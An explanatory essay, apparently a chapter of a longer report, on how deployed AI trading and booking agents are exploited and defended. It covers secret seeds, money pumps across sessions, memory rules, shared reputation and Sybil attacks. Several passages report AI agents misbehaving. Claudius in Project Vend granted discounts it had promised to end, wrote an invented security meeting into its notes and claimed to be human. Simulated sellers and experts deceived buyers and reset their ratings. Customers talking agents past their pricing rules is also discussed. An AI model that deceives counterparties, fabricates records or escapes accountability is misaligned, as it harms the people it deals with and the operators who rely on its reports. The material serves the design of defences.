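Room type and night are harder to vary. Suppose the draw makes the assistant agree to 160 dollars once in 200 times. A traveller who would accept any of three room types on any of 14 nights has 42 draws and a 19 percent chance of getting that price at least once. Somebody who needs a particular room type on a particular night has one draw and a 0.5 percent chance.

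With this choice, a lucky answer is available to everyone. If the hotel has 60 rooms of one type and all the guests hear about the lucky answer, it loses 1,200 dollars on one night in 200, or 6 dollars a night on average. With fresh draws, it would lose the same average amount if each of 60 guests asked once, but 1,200 dollars every night if all 60 kept asking until they succeeded.

If the seed leaks, anyone with a good copy of the agent can again predict its choices, and the operator may see nothing unusual. The seed should therefore be in the software around the model rather than in the instructions, which a customer might persuade the agent to repeat. Each operator also needs its own seed, so that one leak doesn't expose thousands of businesses.

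Changing the seed regularly limits the damage from a leak but gives everybody a new random draw. If the hotel changed it daily, someone who asked about the same room once a day would have an 84 percent chance of an agreement at 160 dollars within a year. The hotel can avoid this by using each new seed only for nights not yet on sale.

A traveller who can query the deployed agent for free can find the hotel's minimum by bisection even if the seed stays perfectly secret, and consistent answers make her search easier. Keeping the seed secret only stops her from knowing the minimum in advance and from waiting for a lower one.

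The seed also causes problems elsewhere. An absent-minded agent needs independent draws, but the seed produces the same draw whenever the input repeats. In the trust game, a hidden seed leaves Alice knowing only the odds, which wasn't enough for her. An operator could have the agent follow a fixed, public rule about honouring agreements and use the seed only where the agent competes with the other side, such as when choosing which invoices to examine.

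### Prices that are wrong on average

Neither fixed nor random answers help an agent with incoherent prices. If the agent that priced rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.5 never changes its quotes, an exploiter can repeatedly make 10 dollars on a pair of 100-dollar tickets. Models can repeat the same incoherent answers almost every time, as the stock forecasts showed.

Randomness doesn't remove the error. If the agent randomly raises or lowers each price by 5 dollars, the two prices add up to between 100 and 120 dollars, and the exploiter still makes 10 dollars on average from selling one ticket of each kind. If the exploiter can ask again for free, it keeps asking until both prices are high and makes 20 dollars.

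The same noise harms an agent that is coherent on average. Suppose its prices average 60 dollars for the rain ticket and 40 for the other. An exploiter who can ask repeatedly buys a rain ticket at 55, sells one at 65, and makes 10 dollars whatever the weather. A secret seed stops this by fixing the price of each ticket, but the fixed prices may be inconsistent with each other. If the operator draws the two prices separately, half of all seeds make them add up to 110 or 90 dollars, and the exploiter makes 10 dollars on each pair of tickets until the operator changes the seed. To avoid this, the operator should draw only the rain price and subtract it from 100 to get the other.

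Random answers also fail to stop money pumps. If the camera owner from the first example accepts each swap only half the time, a full round takes six offers on average instead of three. If each offer costs the trader 5 cents, the average profit per round falls from $2.85 to $2.70. The remedy is to correct the owner's preferences or check each new trade against earlier ones.

### How exactly current models repeat themselves

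A seed fixes the random draws but not the rounding errors that vary with server load. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that an operator has to control both to repeat an answer exactly.

Small rounding errors can change a model's output. Thinking Machines asked an open-weight Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

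Models that reason at length before answering are more sensitive to small numerical differences, because an early difference can change the rest of the reasoning. The 2025 paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors changed the answers. A copy on different hardware may therefore give different answers from the deployed agent even if everything else matches.

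A model's decisions repeat more reliably than its wording. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) collected 120 texts from each of three models at temperature 0. All of GPT-4.1's texts were different, as were 70 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 27.5 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents five times on each of 20 questions, also at temperature 0, and compared only their sequences of actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same steps every time, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3.

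*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the final answer changed when a Qwen model was given 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load, with no random sampling. On ordinary software, the wording changed for 790 problems and the answer for 33, or 2.5 percent. A customer who returns at a busier hour may therefore get a different decision from an agent that is supposed to have fixed answers. This is a small opportunity for exploiters compared with ordinary resampling, but the operator gains no protection from the variation, because an exploiter with a copy can still predict the usual answer.

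Exact repetition used to slow servers down considerably. *LLM-42* (2026) found that with the earlier method, a single request that needed it could cut the output of a whole batch by 56 percent, and suggests that this is why companies mostly used it for debugging. Xin and colleagues' system takes only 4 to 17 percent longer per token than ordinary software. It also repeats random answers. They generated 512 answers with seeded sampling on each of three models, and all of them came out identical when the server was handling different requests. A secret seed works only if answers repeat in this way. The guarantee holds only for one model on one installation with unchanged settings, so an upgrade can change every answer.

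Businesses that rent a model have less control. OpenAI has offered a seed setting but warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the company's newer interface lacks the setting. Microsoft also says answers often vary even with the same seed. Anthropic rejects requests that change the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

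A provider can also change the model without the customer doing anything. During the research for *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), a hosted Gemma model began to behave differently under identical code, settings and prompts. The average answer shrank from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of 300 answers were empty because the model had used up its allowance on reasoning.

A hotel can avoid most of these problems by letting ordinary software set the price. The software combines the seed with the room type and night, then passes the result to the assistant, which only has to put it into words and can vary the wording freely. A persuasive guest might still get the assistant to name a lower figure, so the booking system has to reject any price that the software didn't produce.

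## What persistent memory and standing commitments change

Booking software can reject a bad price without a record of earlier conversations. But it can't detect a money pump by checking each price separately, because every trade in the pump has an acceptable price and only the whole series loses money. Stopping the series requires either a record of earlier trades or a rule that makes such a series unprofitable for the exploiter from the start.

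### One swap per session

The camera owner from the first example prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a dollar. If all three swaps took place in one conversation, it might notice that it was about to buy back its original camera. A trader can prevent this by making each offer in a new session.

| Session | Agent has at the start | Offer | Agent has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 100 dollars | C for A and 1 dollar | C and 99 dollars |
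| 2 | C and 99 dollars | B for C and 1 dollar | B and 98 dollars |
| 3 | B and 98 dollars | A for B and 1 dollar | A and 97 dollars |

In every session the agent pays a dollar for a camera it prefers, and an operator who read any single transcript would find nothing wrong. The agent knows what it owns, since it couldn't trade otherwise. But at the start of session 3 it is in the same position as an agent that bought camera B in a shop the day before and has never swapped anything.

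### The smallest record that stops the pump

Suppose the operator gives the agent a memory store. What the agent has to write there depends on the rule it follows.

| What the agent records | Rule | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Never |
| Total fees paid | Pay no more than 3 dollars in all | A and 97 dollars |
| Each camera it gives up, and its balance at the time | Don't take a camera back with less money than before | B and 98 dollars |
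| Each camera it gives up, and its balance at the time | Don't accept anything worse than what it gave up | C and 99 dollars |

The running total is a single number, and it limits the loss to one round. But three fees for real improvements also add up to 3 dollars, so the agent would also stop making useful swaps.

The other two rules need one recorded line per swap, such as "gave up A, with 100 dollars in the bank". An agent that only refuses to buy back old cameras stops with B and 98 dollars, which by its own preferences is worse than the A and 100 dollars it began with. An agent that refuses anything worse than what it gave up stops sooner. In session 2 it refuses B and 98 dollars because that is worse than the A and 100 dollars it used to have. It keeps C and 99 dollars, which it prefers to its starting position. An agent that foresaw all three offers would end up with the same result.

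To detect a Dutch book that spans sessions, the agent needs a list of its open bets, so that it can check each new bet against those it already holds. Its bank balance isn't enough, because money spent on good and bad bets looks the same until the bets settle.

### Choosing by what one has turned down

Philosophers have studied rules of this kind mainly for agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent can't compare certain options, even when one of them is made slightly better. For example, an agent that manages a family's heirlooms may have no preference between a violin and a painting, even if one of them comes with 50 dollars. If the agent has the violin, it may accept a trader's offer to swap it for the painting. It may then accept a second offer to give up the painting and 50 dollars for the violin, which leaves it with the original violin and 50 dollars less.

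Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, defends such agents with a policy of never choosing an option they consider worse than one they earlier turned down. The agent turned down the violin when it still had the 50 dollars, so it refuses to take the violin back without them. It keeps the painting, which doesn't go against its preferences because it has no preference between the painting and the violin minus 50 dollars.

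*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) extends the idea to whole plans. The agent finds the plans acceptable to it now, then picks one that was not clearly worse than another of them at any earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain.

The proof requires preferences without cycles, so it doesn't cover the camera owner. Suppose the owner has refused to swap C for B, and the trader repeats the offer. Thornley's policy forbids accepting, because B is still worse than the A the owner gave up, but it also forbids refusing, because C is worse than the B the owner has now turned down.

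An agent with circular preferences can instead use resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen introduced in 1990. A resolute agent chooses a plan at the outset and carries it out, even if that means later refusing something it would prefer at that moment. If the first two camera swaps are free and only the last costs a dollar, the agent can end up with A, B, C or A minus a dollar. None of these is best, because the preferences are circular, but *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a weaker test. It excludes an option if the agent prefers some other option both to that option and to everything that option beats. The test excludes only A minus a dollar, because the agent prefers A both to it and to C, the only option it beats. The agent can therefore plan to take B and stop there.

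An agent that makes a new plan before each swap may also aim for B. But when the last offer arrives, it can no longer have A for free, so nothing rules out ending up with A minus a dollar, and it pays the dollar.

*Money-Pump Arguments* nevertheless argues against resolute choice, on the grounds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. An option the agent has already lost is therefore no reason to refuse one it prefers. An operator can leave open whether resolute choice is rational, because it wants an agent that keeps its money and a resolute agent does so.

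### What a stateless agent can still do

All of these defences depend on the agent's past. Thornley's policy needs a record of what the agent turned down, Petersen's rule needs the plans it once had, and resolute choice needs the plan it adopted. The conversation contains this information within one session, but a new session starts without it. When a stateless agent holds the painting and a trader offers it the violin for an extra 50 dollars, it has no evidence that it ever owned the violin.

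Petersen distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences force on it from losses that they only permit. An agent without circular preferences is safe from forced losses, even if it considers one offer at a time and knows nothing about later ones. But an exploiter who can easily repeat each offer until the agent accepts can also cause the losses that the agent's preferences only permit.

A stateless agent can prevent this by swapping only for something it definitely prefers. If its preferences are also transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z, then each swap gives it something it prefers to everything it had before. No series of swaps can then leave it with a worse version of what it started with. This rule needs no memory, but it makes the agent miss some gains. If a trader wanted to swap the painting for the violin and would later have swapped back and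 added 50 dollars, the agent would refuse the first swap and never get the money.

The operator can also write a plan into the agent's instructions, which every session receives. "Stop when you own B" works because the agent can see what it owns, but "Accept only the first offer" doesn't, because the agent, like the absent-minded driver, can't tell whether the offer it faces is the first.

### Agents that don't know the next offer

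An agent that knew which offers were coming would have less need for a record, but deployed agents rarely know this. Philosophers disagree about what a loss proves when the agent lacked that knowledge.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but can't compare A with C. A trader lets it choose between A and C, then offers B in exchange for C and a cent, and finally A in exchange for B and another cent. If the agent chooses C and accepts both swaps, it ends up with A minus 2 cents, although it could have had A for free. If it had known all the offers in advance, it would have chosen A at the start. On one view, the loss therefore shows only that the agent was ignorant, not that its preferences are flawed. On another view, artificial agents will often trade without knowing what comes next, so we can't predict much about how they will fare from an argument restricted to well-informed agents.

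The second view describes a hotel's assistant better, since nobody gives it a list of next week's requests. But a record can partly replace foresight. If the agent remembers turning down A, Thornley's policy makes it refuse B, which is worse than A, and it keeps C without paying anything. (If the trader repeated the offer, the agent would reach the same deadlock as the camera owner.)

An agent whose rule is to let past refusals restrict its later choices might become less flexible over time, and after enough choices it might behave as if it could compare all its options. Petersen addresses this worry because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build agents that let people shut them down. Petersen argues that the problem doesn't arise if the agent knows what options it may face. For agents that don't know, he proves that the rule fills in none of the missing preferences if no new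 options appear. If new options do appear, the number of preferences it fills in can't exceed the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another.

For a business, the more practical problem is that refusals go out of date. A hotel that turned down 170 dollars for a room in July might happily accept 160 in November. Under Thornley's policy, its assistant could accept the lower offer only if it treated a November room as a different good. Someone has to decide which differences make a good distinct and when an old refusal expires.

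### Rules that need no memory

A written minimum price applies in every session, whether or not the agent knows what happened in the others. The same is true of many standing rules, but not all of them stop a money pump.

| Rule | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum price for each item | Any sale below that price | Cheap sales in a slack week that would be better than none |
| Cap on a single payment | One large overpayment | Bargains above the cap |
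| Monthly cap on swap fees | A money pump, once it reaches the cap | Worthwhile swaps later in the month |
| Swap only for something definitely better | Losses from incomplete preferences | Neutral swaps that would lead to a gain |
| One price list for all goods | Every money pump among those goods | Tastes that no single list can express |

A monthly cap limits the camera owner's losses, but a cap on single payments doesn't, because each fee is only a dollar. If the payment software allows 20 dollars a month for swap fees, the trader collects 20 dollars in January and has to wait until February for more. The software tracks the total, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything. But somebody who wants to harm the owner can use up the allowance so that the agent can't swap anything for the rest of the month.

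A single price list prevents the money pump. Suppose the operator values camera A at 320 dollars, B at 310 and C at 300, and has the agent use those values for every swap. The agent will pay up to 10 dollars to move from C to B and up to 10 more to move from B to A, but it demands at least 20 dollars to move from A to C. A trader who takes the agent through the full cycle therefore can't profit, however many sessions the trades span.

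The list achieves this by overriding the agent's preferences. An owner who would pay to replace the heavy A with the light C can no longer do so. The list must also price both the violin and the painting, which the heirloom agent couldn't compare. If market prices change and the list doesn't, traders can buy whatever is now underpriced.

An operator can write any of these rules into the agent's instructions, but a persuasive customer may talk a language model out of following them. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated market for testing AI shopkeepers, avoids this problem by using an ordinary program to decide what each supplier charges and a language model only to put the decisions into words. An acceptance counts only if it matches the program's latest quote, so no argument can push a supplier below its minimum.

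The minimum protected the suppliers from losses but not from hard bargaining. Claude Opus 4.7, the best negotiator, on average bargained honest suppliers 81 percent of the way down from the public reference price to the hidden minimum.

### Whether agents use what they remember

In *E-Commerce Bench*, each AI agent ran up to four online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. The agents had good reason to remember past prices because they repeatedly bought the same items from the same suppliers. When the text of a run grew too long, the software deleted the oldest part, but the agent could save up to 20 notes that the software would never delete.

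In one negotiation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to buy 50 units of a herbal medicine. It offered 102 yuan per unit, and the supplier asked for 131.44. The agent then pointed out that it had paid 103.11 for its last order and asked for the same price. The supplier came down to 118.92, and the agent raised its offer to 110, then accepted the supplier's next price of 116.74. Although the agent had recalled its earlier price correctly, it paid 13.63 yuan more per unit, or about 680 yuan more for the whole order.

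The supplier's hidden minimum was still 101.27 yuan, so the old price was still possible. But the supplier had never promised to repeat it, and its pricing program makes smaller concessions to a buyer who raises offers quickly. Remembering a price helps only if the agent is prepared to walk away or keep insisting on it.

Most of the 18 models had this problem. Fan and colleagues compared the price of each repeat order with the lowest price the agent had already paid that supplier for the item. They then randomly shuffled each agent's prices to see how much it would have overpaid if its prices had followed no trend. Sixteen models overpaid by more than they would have with shuffled prices, and the median model's overpayment was 37 percent larger. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did clearly better than chance, with an overpayment 17 percent smaller.

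The experiment can't show whether the software had deleted the old price or the agent had it and ignored it. Only 2.1 percent of the agents' actions involved their notes, and they repeated 746 of their 2,180 catalogue and supplier searches word for word. But using notes more often doesn't seem to have been enough to get lower prices. GPT-5.5 used its notes most, about 135 times per run, and its repeat orders were no cheaper than expected by chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash used its notes about 13 times per run and did slightly better.

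The agents also went back to suppliers who cheated them. About a quarter of the suppliers were fraudulent, and 943 of the 1,141 deals with these suppliers were for items the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. People in the money-pump experiments learned fastest when they saw the loss within moments. Here, faulty goods came back days after the sale, and the agent had to look up which supplier had sent them.

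*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn when they keep their full history. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, haggled as buyer and seller in 20 successive negotiations and could read all the earlier ones. Across 49 combinations of instructions, the agent under study mostly did no better in the last five negotiations than in the first five. Both sides had the history, though, so learning by one could have cancelled out learning by the other.

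Liu and colleagues then used the history in a more structured way, by having a second model read the past negotiations and learn to imitate the opponent. Before each message, the agent drafted five replies, simulated the rest of the negotiation against the imitation for each one, and sent the reply with the best result. With three other models, each playing two roles in each of two games, this improved the average result in all 12 comparisons, although some gains were small compared with the random variation. Simply letting a model reason for longer sometimes made its results worse.

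The imitation also became more accurate as the history grew, so the old transcripts did contain useful information, but the agents lacked a way to use it. The method takes many extra model calls for every message. An exploiter with transcripts of its own earlier negotiations can also use it to imitate an agent, even without a copy of that agent. If the agent is stateless, only the exploiter then learns from experience.

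### A shop that went back to discounts

In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop with real customers in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with employees over a messaging service. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it had tools for keeping notes. Employees talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

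One employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after further discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the plan was in Claudius's notes, so the agent may have forgotten it or remembered it and given in again. The company says memory was a substantial difficulty in the experiment, but it also suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. Either way, the announcement didn't bind the shop. If the operators had removed the agent's ability to issue codes, forgetting the plan would have done no harm, but the agent also couldn't have compensated a customer with a justified complaint.

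For the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the operators switched to newer models and changed much of the set-up. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and this very small record made it less likely to sell at a loss. The instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts such procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory because they help workers avoid known mistakes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but nobody can say how much each change contributed because so many were made at once.

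Another change, requiring a second agent acting as chief executive to approve financial decisions, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items fell by half. But the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Restricting one kind of concession saves little if the agent can grant another kind instead. Requiring approval also adds little when the approver is as easy to persuade as the agent making the request.

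The operators kept one limit outside the models. Claudius could not make payments itself, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. This safeguard is dependable, but it takes up an employee's time and slows the shop.

### What memory costs

A memory store gives an exploiter something new to attack. Suppose a customer tells a hotel's assistant that the manager has approved a discount, and the assistant believes this one time in 200. The customer has to fool a stateless assistant again in every session. But if the assistant records the claim in its notes as a fact, one success is enough, because every later session starts with the false approval in those notes.

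Claudius accepted claims of this kind. During a vote on a name for the new executive, an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that another employee had been elected chief executive of the shop, and the operators had to step in.

An operator can reduce the danger by recording only confirmed events, such as completed payments and bookings. A record of these events is enough to stop the camera pump. But the agent then can't learn anything that customers merely tell it, including a true warning about a dishonest supplier.

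Notes about customers also create a privacy risk, because a stranger may get the agent to repeat them. The operator can often avoid this by leaving out names, which a list of the agent's own possessions and fees doesn't need. A record of every offer the agent has accepted or refused puts the owner at risk, because anyone who reads it learns the agent's reservation price almost exactly, without asking the ten questions of a bisection search.

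Regular customers can also mislead a seller that remembers their refusals, like the buyer who turned down $500 to get a price of $250.

Persistent memory also makes errors last longer. In the first phase of Anthropic's experiment, Claudius claimed for a time to be a human who could deliver goods in person. It then wrote in its notes that it had met the company's security staff and learned that someone had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. The false note happened to help, because Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to work, but a note about an invented debt or delivery could have misled every later session that read it.

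Even an accurate note can mislead. In one run of *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.5 ordered 20 more smartphones from a supplier, at a higher price, because they had a "clean return history". None of the first twelve had come back, but only four had been sold, and returns take several days, so it was too early for any. Ten days after the reorder, half the phones sold from the lot were coming back.

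## Shared reputation, blacklists and warnings between agents

An agent that relies on its own notes has to lose to a dishonest counterparty before it can avoid them. If agents share what they learn, one agent's loss can protect the others. This works even for stateless agents, because an operator can load the shared information at the start of every session. How much it helps depends on what the agents share and how hard it is for the exploiter to make that information useless.

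### Names and tactics

Suppose a guest who calls himself Mark Hill tells a hotel's assistant that the manager has approved a discount, and gets 20 dollars off his room. The hotel later discovers the lie. It can pass on three kinds of information:

| What the hotel shares | Example | If he changes his name | If he changes his tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rating | Mark Hill: 1 bad deal out of 4 | Useless | Still applies |
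| An entry on a blacklist | Refuse Mark Hill | Useless | Still applies |
| A description of the tactic | Guests may falsely claim the manager's approval | Still applies | Useless |

Ratings and blacklist entries are attached to a name, so Hill can escape both by opening a new e-mail account. He also loses the three good deals on his record, but that matters only if hotels treat guests with a good record better than strangers. A description of the trick works against anyone who tries it, whatever name they use, until somebody thinks of a different pretext.

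If hotels tell each other his name and tactics, he has to change both. Changing tactics usually costs more. A new e-mail address is free, but the two rounds of testing in the coffee-market example cost 1,575 dollars.

### Punishment by strangers

Economists have long asked what keeps traders honest when they rarely meet the same partner twice. In a standard model, two honest traders gain 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the honest partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Traders meet new partners at random after each deal, so a victim may never get to retaliate.

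*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can enforce honesty if other members punish a trader who cheats one of them. In one of its results, each trader knows only their own experience. A victim starts to cheat everybody they meet, the new victims do the same, and eventually the cheating reaches the trader who started it. If everyone expects this, nobody has a reason to cheat first. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) proved that this contagious punishment can work even when traders can't recognise their partners, and that it still works with a small amount of error.

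AI agents are poorly suited to this kind of enforcement. A stateless agent forgets that someone cheated it, so it never passes the punishment on. Large populations are also a problem. If 10,000 agents each trade once an hour and cheat by mistake once in 1,000 trades, about ten cheat every hour and the punishment never ends. Ellison's result holds when mistakes are so rare that the whole population seldom makes one.

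Kandori's other main result is more useful here. A community can achieve any outcome that benefits everyone if each trader carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. This works only if traders cannot discard their labels.

### When a new name is worth its price

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell the story of a woman who won sympathy in an online support group by inventing an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out, she moved on to other groups with new stories. The groups could have protected themselves by distrusting every newcomer, but most newcomers are ill and need help.

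Friedman and Resnick prove that this dilemma is unavoidable when names are free. In a large market where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse terms for a while. If newcomers replace a tenth of the traders in each period, the dues reduce the possible gains from trade by about 5 percent. Such dues were common in early online markets. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and people trading *Magic* cards expected the newcomer to send theirs first.

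Dues deter cheating if they cost more than it earns. Consider a trader with an established name who makes a profit of h on each honest deal. Cheating once brings an extra g, but the market then bars the name. A new name costs f, and for its first n deals the trader makes only l per deal, which is less than h. After those n deals, the trader is back where they started. Cheating and starting again therefore pays if

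g > f + n(h − l)

The right-hand side is the price of the new name plus the profit forgone while buyers distrust it.

Suppose a wholesaler sells towels to hotels' purchasing agents and makes 10 dollars on an honest order. Sending cheap towels at the full price brings in an extra 60 dollars. A new name costs 5 dollars, and hotels demand a 4-dollar discount on a newcomer's first ten orders. Starting again therefore costs 5 + 40 = 45 dollars, so the wholesaler gains 15 dollars each time it cheats and changes its name. If hotels extend the discount to 15 orders, the cost rises to 65 dollars and cheating no longer pays, but every honest newcomer also gives up 60 dollars in discounts.

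The formula depends on two conditions that the market has to enforce. First, a newcomer can't cheat straight away, so hotels have to inspect its towels before paying. If they paid new suppliers in advance, the wholesaler could cheat on its first order under every name, at a cost of only 5 dollars a time. Second, the market bars a name after one offence. If complaints spread so slowly that the wholesaler can fill three bad orders first, it gains 180 dollars, and the discount would have to last for 44 orders to deter it.

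Charging more for names avoids the need for dues but excludes people. A 60-dollar registration fee would stop the wholesaler from cheating, but it would also keep out an honest seller who expects to make 50 dollars in total. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee can be too high for poor traders and still too low to deter rich ones.

One proposed remedy is to give traders pseudonyms they cannot replace. An intermediary checks each applicant's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each market. Cryptography lets the intermediary sign the pseudonym without reading it, much as someone might sign the outside of an envelope that has carbon paper inside, so it knows who has a pseudonym but not which one. Traders who lose their standing can return only under an uncertified name, which everybody distrusts. For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to the owner, who could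 otherwise start a thousand copies and have each one ask for its own.

### Many names at once

An exploiter can also use several names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proved that these attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that everyone has equal resources.

The towel wholesaler can avoid the dues with a Sybil attack, in which it registers a supplier and a few invented hotels and has the hotels place the first 15 orders. Because it controls both sides, it pays the discounts to itself. It spends only the price of the names and any commission, and ends up with a trusted supplier that has never delivered a towel. The invented hotels can also give the supplier good ratings and complain about its competitors.

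If traders can sell their names, the wholesaler can instead buy an established name from someone who is leaving the market. Its cost of starting again is then the price of that name or f + n(h − l), whichever is lower.

### How much a fast warning saves

A warning limits how often an exploiter can use a tactic. Suppose 10,000 deployed agents share a weakness that costs each of them 20 dollars once, and an exploiter reaches 50 of them an hour. Without a warning, the exploiter can reach all of them in 200 hours.

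| Time until the warning takes effect | Agents that lose money | Total loss, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | 1,000 |
| 24 hours | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| 1 week | 8,400 | 168,000 |
| No warning | 10,000 | 200,000 |

A warning that takes 24 hours to arrive prevents 88 percent of the losses but doesn't make the tactic unprofitable. If the exploiter spent 1,500 dollars finding it, 75 successes recover that money in an hour and a half, before counting the cost of attempts. To deter the search, warnings would have to arrive faster than that, or the exploiter would have to work more slowly.

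Within the 24 hours, somebody also has to notice the loss, report it, check the report and send it out, and the other operators have to act on it. Software can report unusual trades within seconds, but the more the service relies on unchecked reports, the more false ones it will pass on.

The exploiter can respond by moving faster. At 5,000 agents an hour, it finishes in two hours, so a warning issued after 24 hours comes too late to protect any of them. Rate limits alone do little against a patient exploiter, but combined with warnings they help, because they give a warning time to reach agents before the exploiter does.

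A warning's coverage matters as much as its speed. If 40 percent of operators don't receive the warning or don't act on it, an exploiter that has already taken money from 1,200 agents on the first day can still exploit 3,520 of the remaining 8,800. In total, 4,720 agents lose money instead of 1,200. Losses are higher if the agents are stateless, because each unprotected agent can lose money more than once.

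If a warning only names the exploiter and takes an hour to arrive, the exploiter can buy a new name for 5 dollars every hour and keep collecting 1,000 dollars an hour. A warning that describes the tactic stops this until the exploiter finds another tactic.

### Markets of language models with ratings

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment with a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. The market was run five times, for ten rounds each time. A seller could make a good product for 4 dollars or a poor one for 2, and could advertise either as good. Products advertised as good sold for 8 dollars, and those advertised as poor sold for 3. A seller therefore made 4 dollars on a good product advertised as good and 6 on a poor one advertised as good. A deceived buyer lost 4 dollars, found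 out after paying, and could give the seller a thumbs-down that everyone could see.

The market also let sellers wipe their ratings and start again, which they did 10.6 times per run on average, or about once per seller. Lei and colleagues also asked sellers hypothetical questions in every round. When told that they had many bad reviews for past fraud, sellers chose a new identity 63.4 percent of the time. Every seller said it would switch to poor products in a final round.

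These figures are stronger evidence that sellers were willing to abandon a bad reputation than that they were good at finding loopholes. The sellers' instructions listed the reset among the available actions and gave profit as the only objective. The resets also earned them nothing, because buyers had enough money to buy every product on sale and did so whatever the seller's rating. A seller pursuing only profit would have cheated on every sale, but only about 13 percent of sales were deceptive.

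Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit called a warrant. A seller staked 8 dollars on a product it advertised as good. A buyer who received a poor product could challenge the claim for 1 dollar and, if right, collect the stake.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit, in dollars | 1,234 | 1,625 |
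| Buyers' total gain, in dollars | 776 | 1,485 |

If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a seller that has put down a deposit and makes a false claim earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. This is less than the 4 dollars it would earn honestly when p exceeds one quarter. The deposit works on new sellers as well as established ones, because the market holds the money before the sale and a seller can't recover it by changing its name. Deposits were less effective when the researchers told sellers that competitors were undercutting them. Deceptive sales then averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

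A market also needs a way to decide whether the seller lied. In the experiment, the software knew the true quality of every product, but a hotel and a guest may disagree about whether a room was quiet, and somebody has to settle the dispute before the deposit is transferred.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied services whose quality the customer can't judge, such as car repairs. In each market, four experts and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1, dealt with each other for 16 rounds. A customer had either a big or a small problem and didn't know which. The expert knew, and could charge for the expensive treatment while providing the cheap one, which fixes only small problems. In some markets the experts kept the same labels throughout, so a customer could recognise one that had failed them. In others the labels changed every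 round. Each condition had 15 markets.

| Customers' total income per market, in dollars | Experts unrecognisable | Experts recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Experts told to maximise their own payoff | 160 | 55 |
| Experts given no objective | 103 | 184 |

The four customers could have made 102 dollars between them by staying away. Being able to recognise the experts helped them in one case and left them well below that figure in the other. Experts told to maximise their own payoff gave every customer with a big problem the cheap treatment, whether or not the customer could recognise them later. Experts without an objective gave these customers the cheap treatment almost every time when customers couldn't recognise them, and 87 percent of the time when they could. Erlei and Meub modelled their experiment on an earlier one with people, in which the rate fell from 73 to 64 percent when customers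 could recognise the experts.

The customers seem to have chosen mainly by price, and went back to cheap experts who had cheated them. They saw only their own history, so the experiment doesn't test a shared record, but it suggests that sharing records won't help much if buyers ignore them. The simulated shopkeepers in *E-Commerce Bench* also ignored records when they returned to fraudulent suppliers. To avoid relying on the model's judgment, an operator can have ordinary software remove badly rated sellers before the agent sees any offers.

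### Registries and payment records in late 2026

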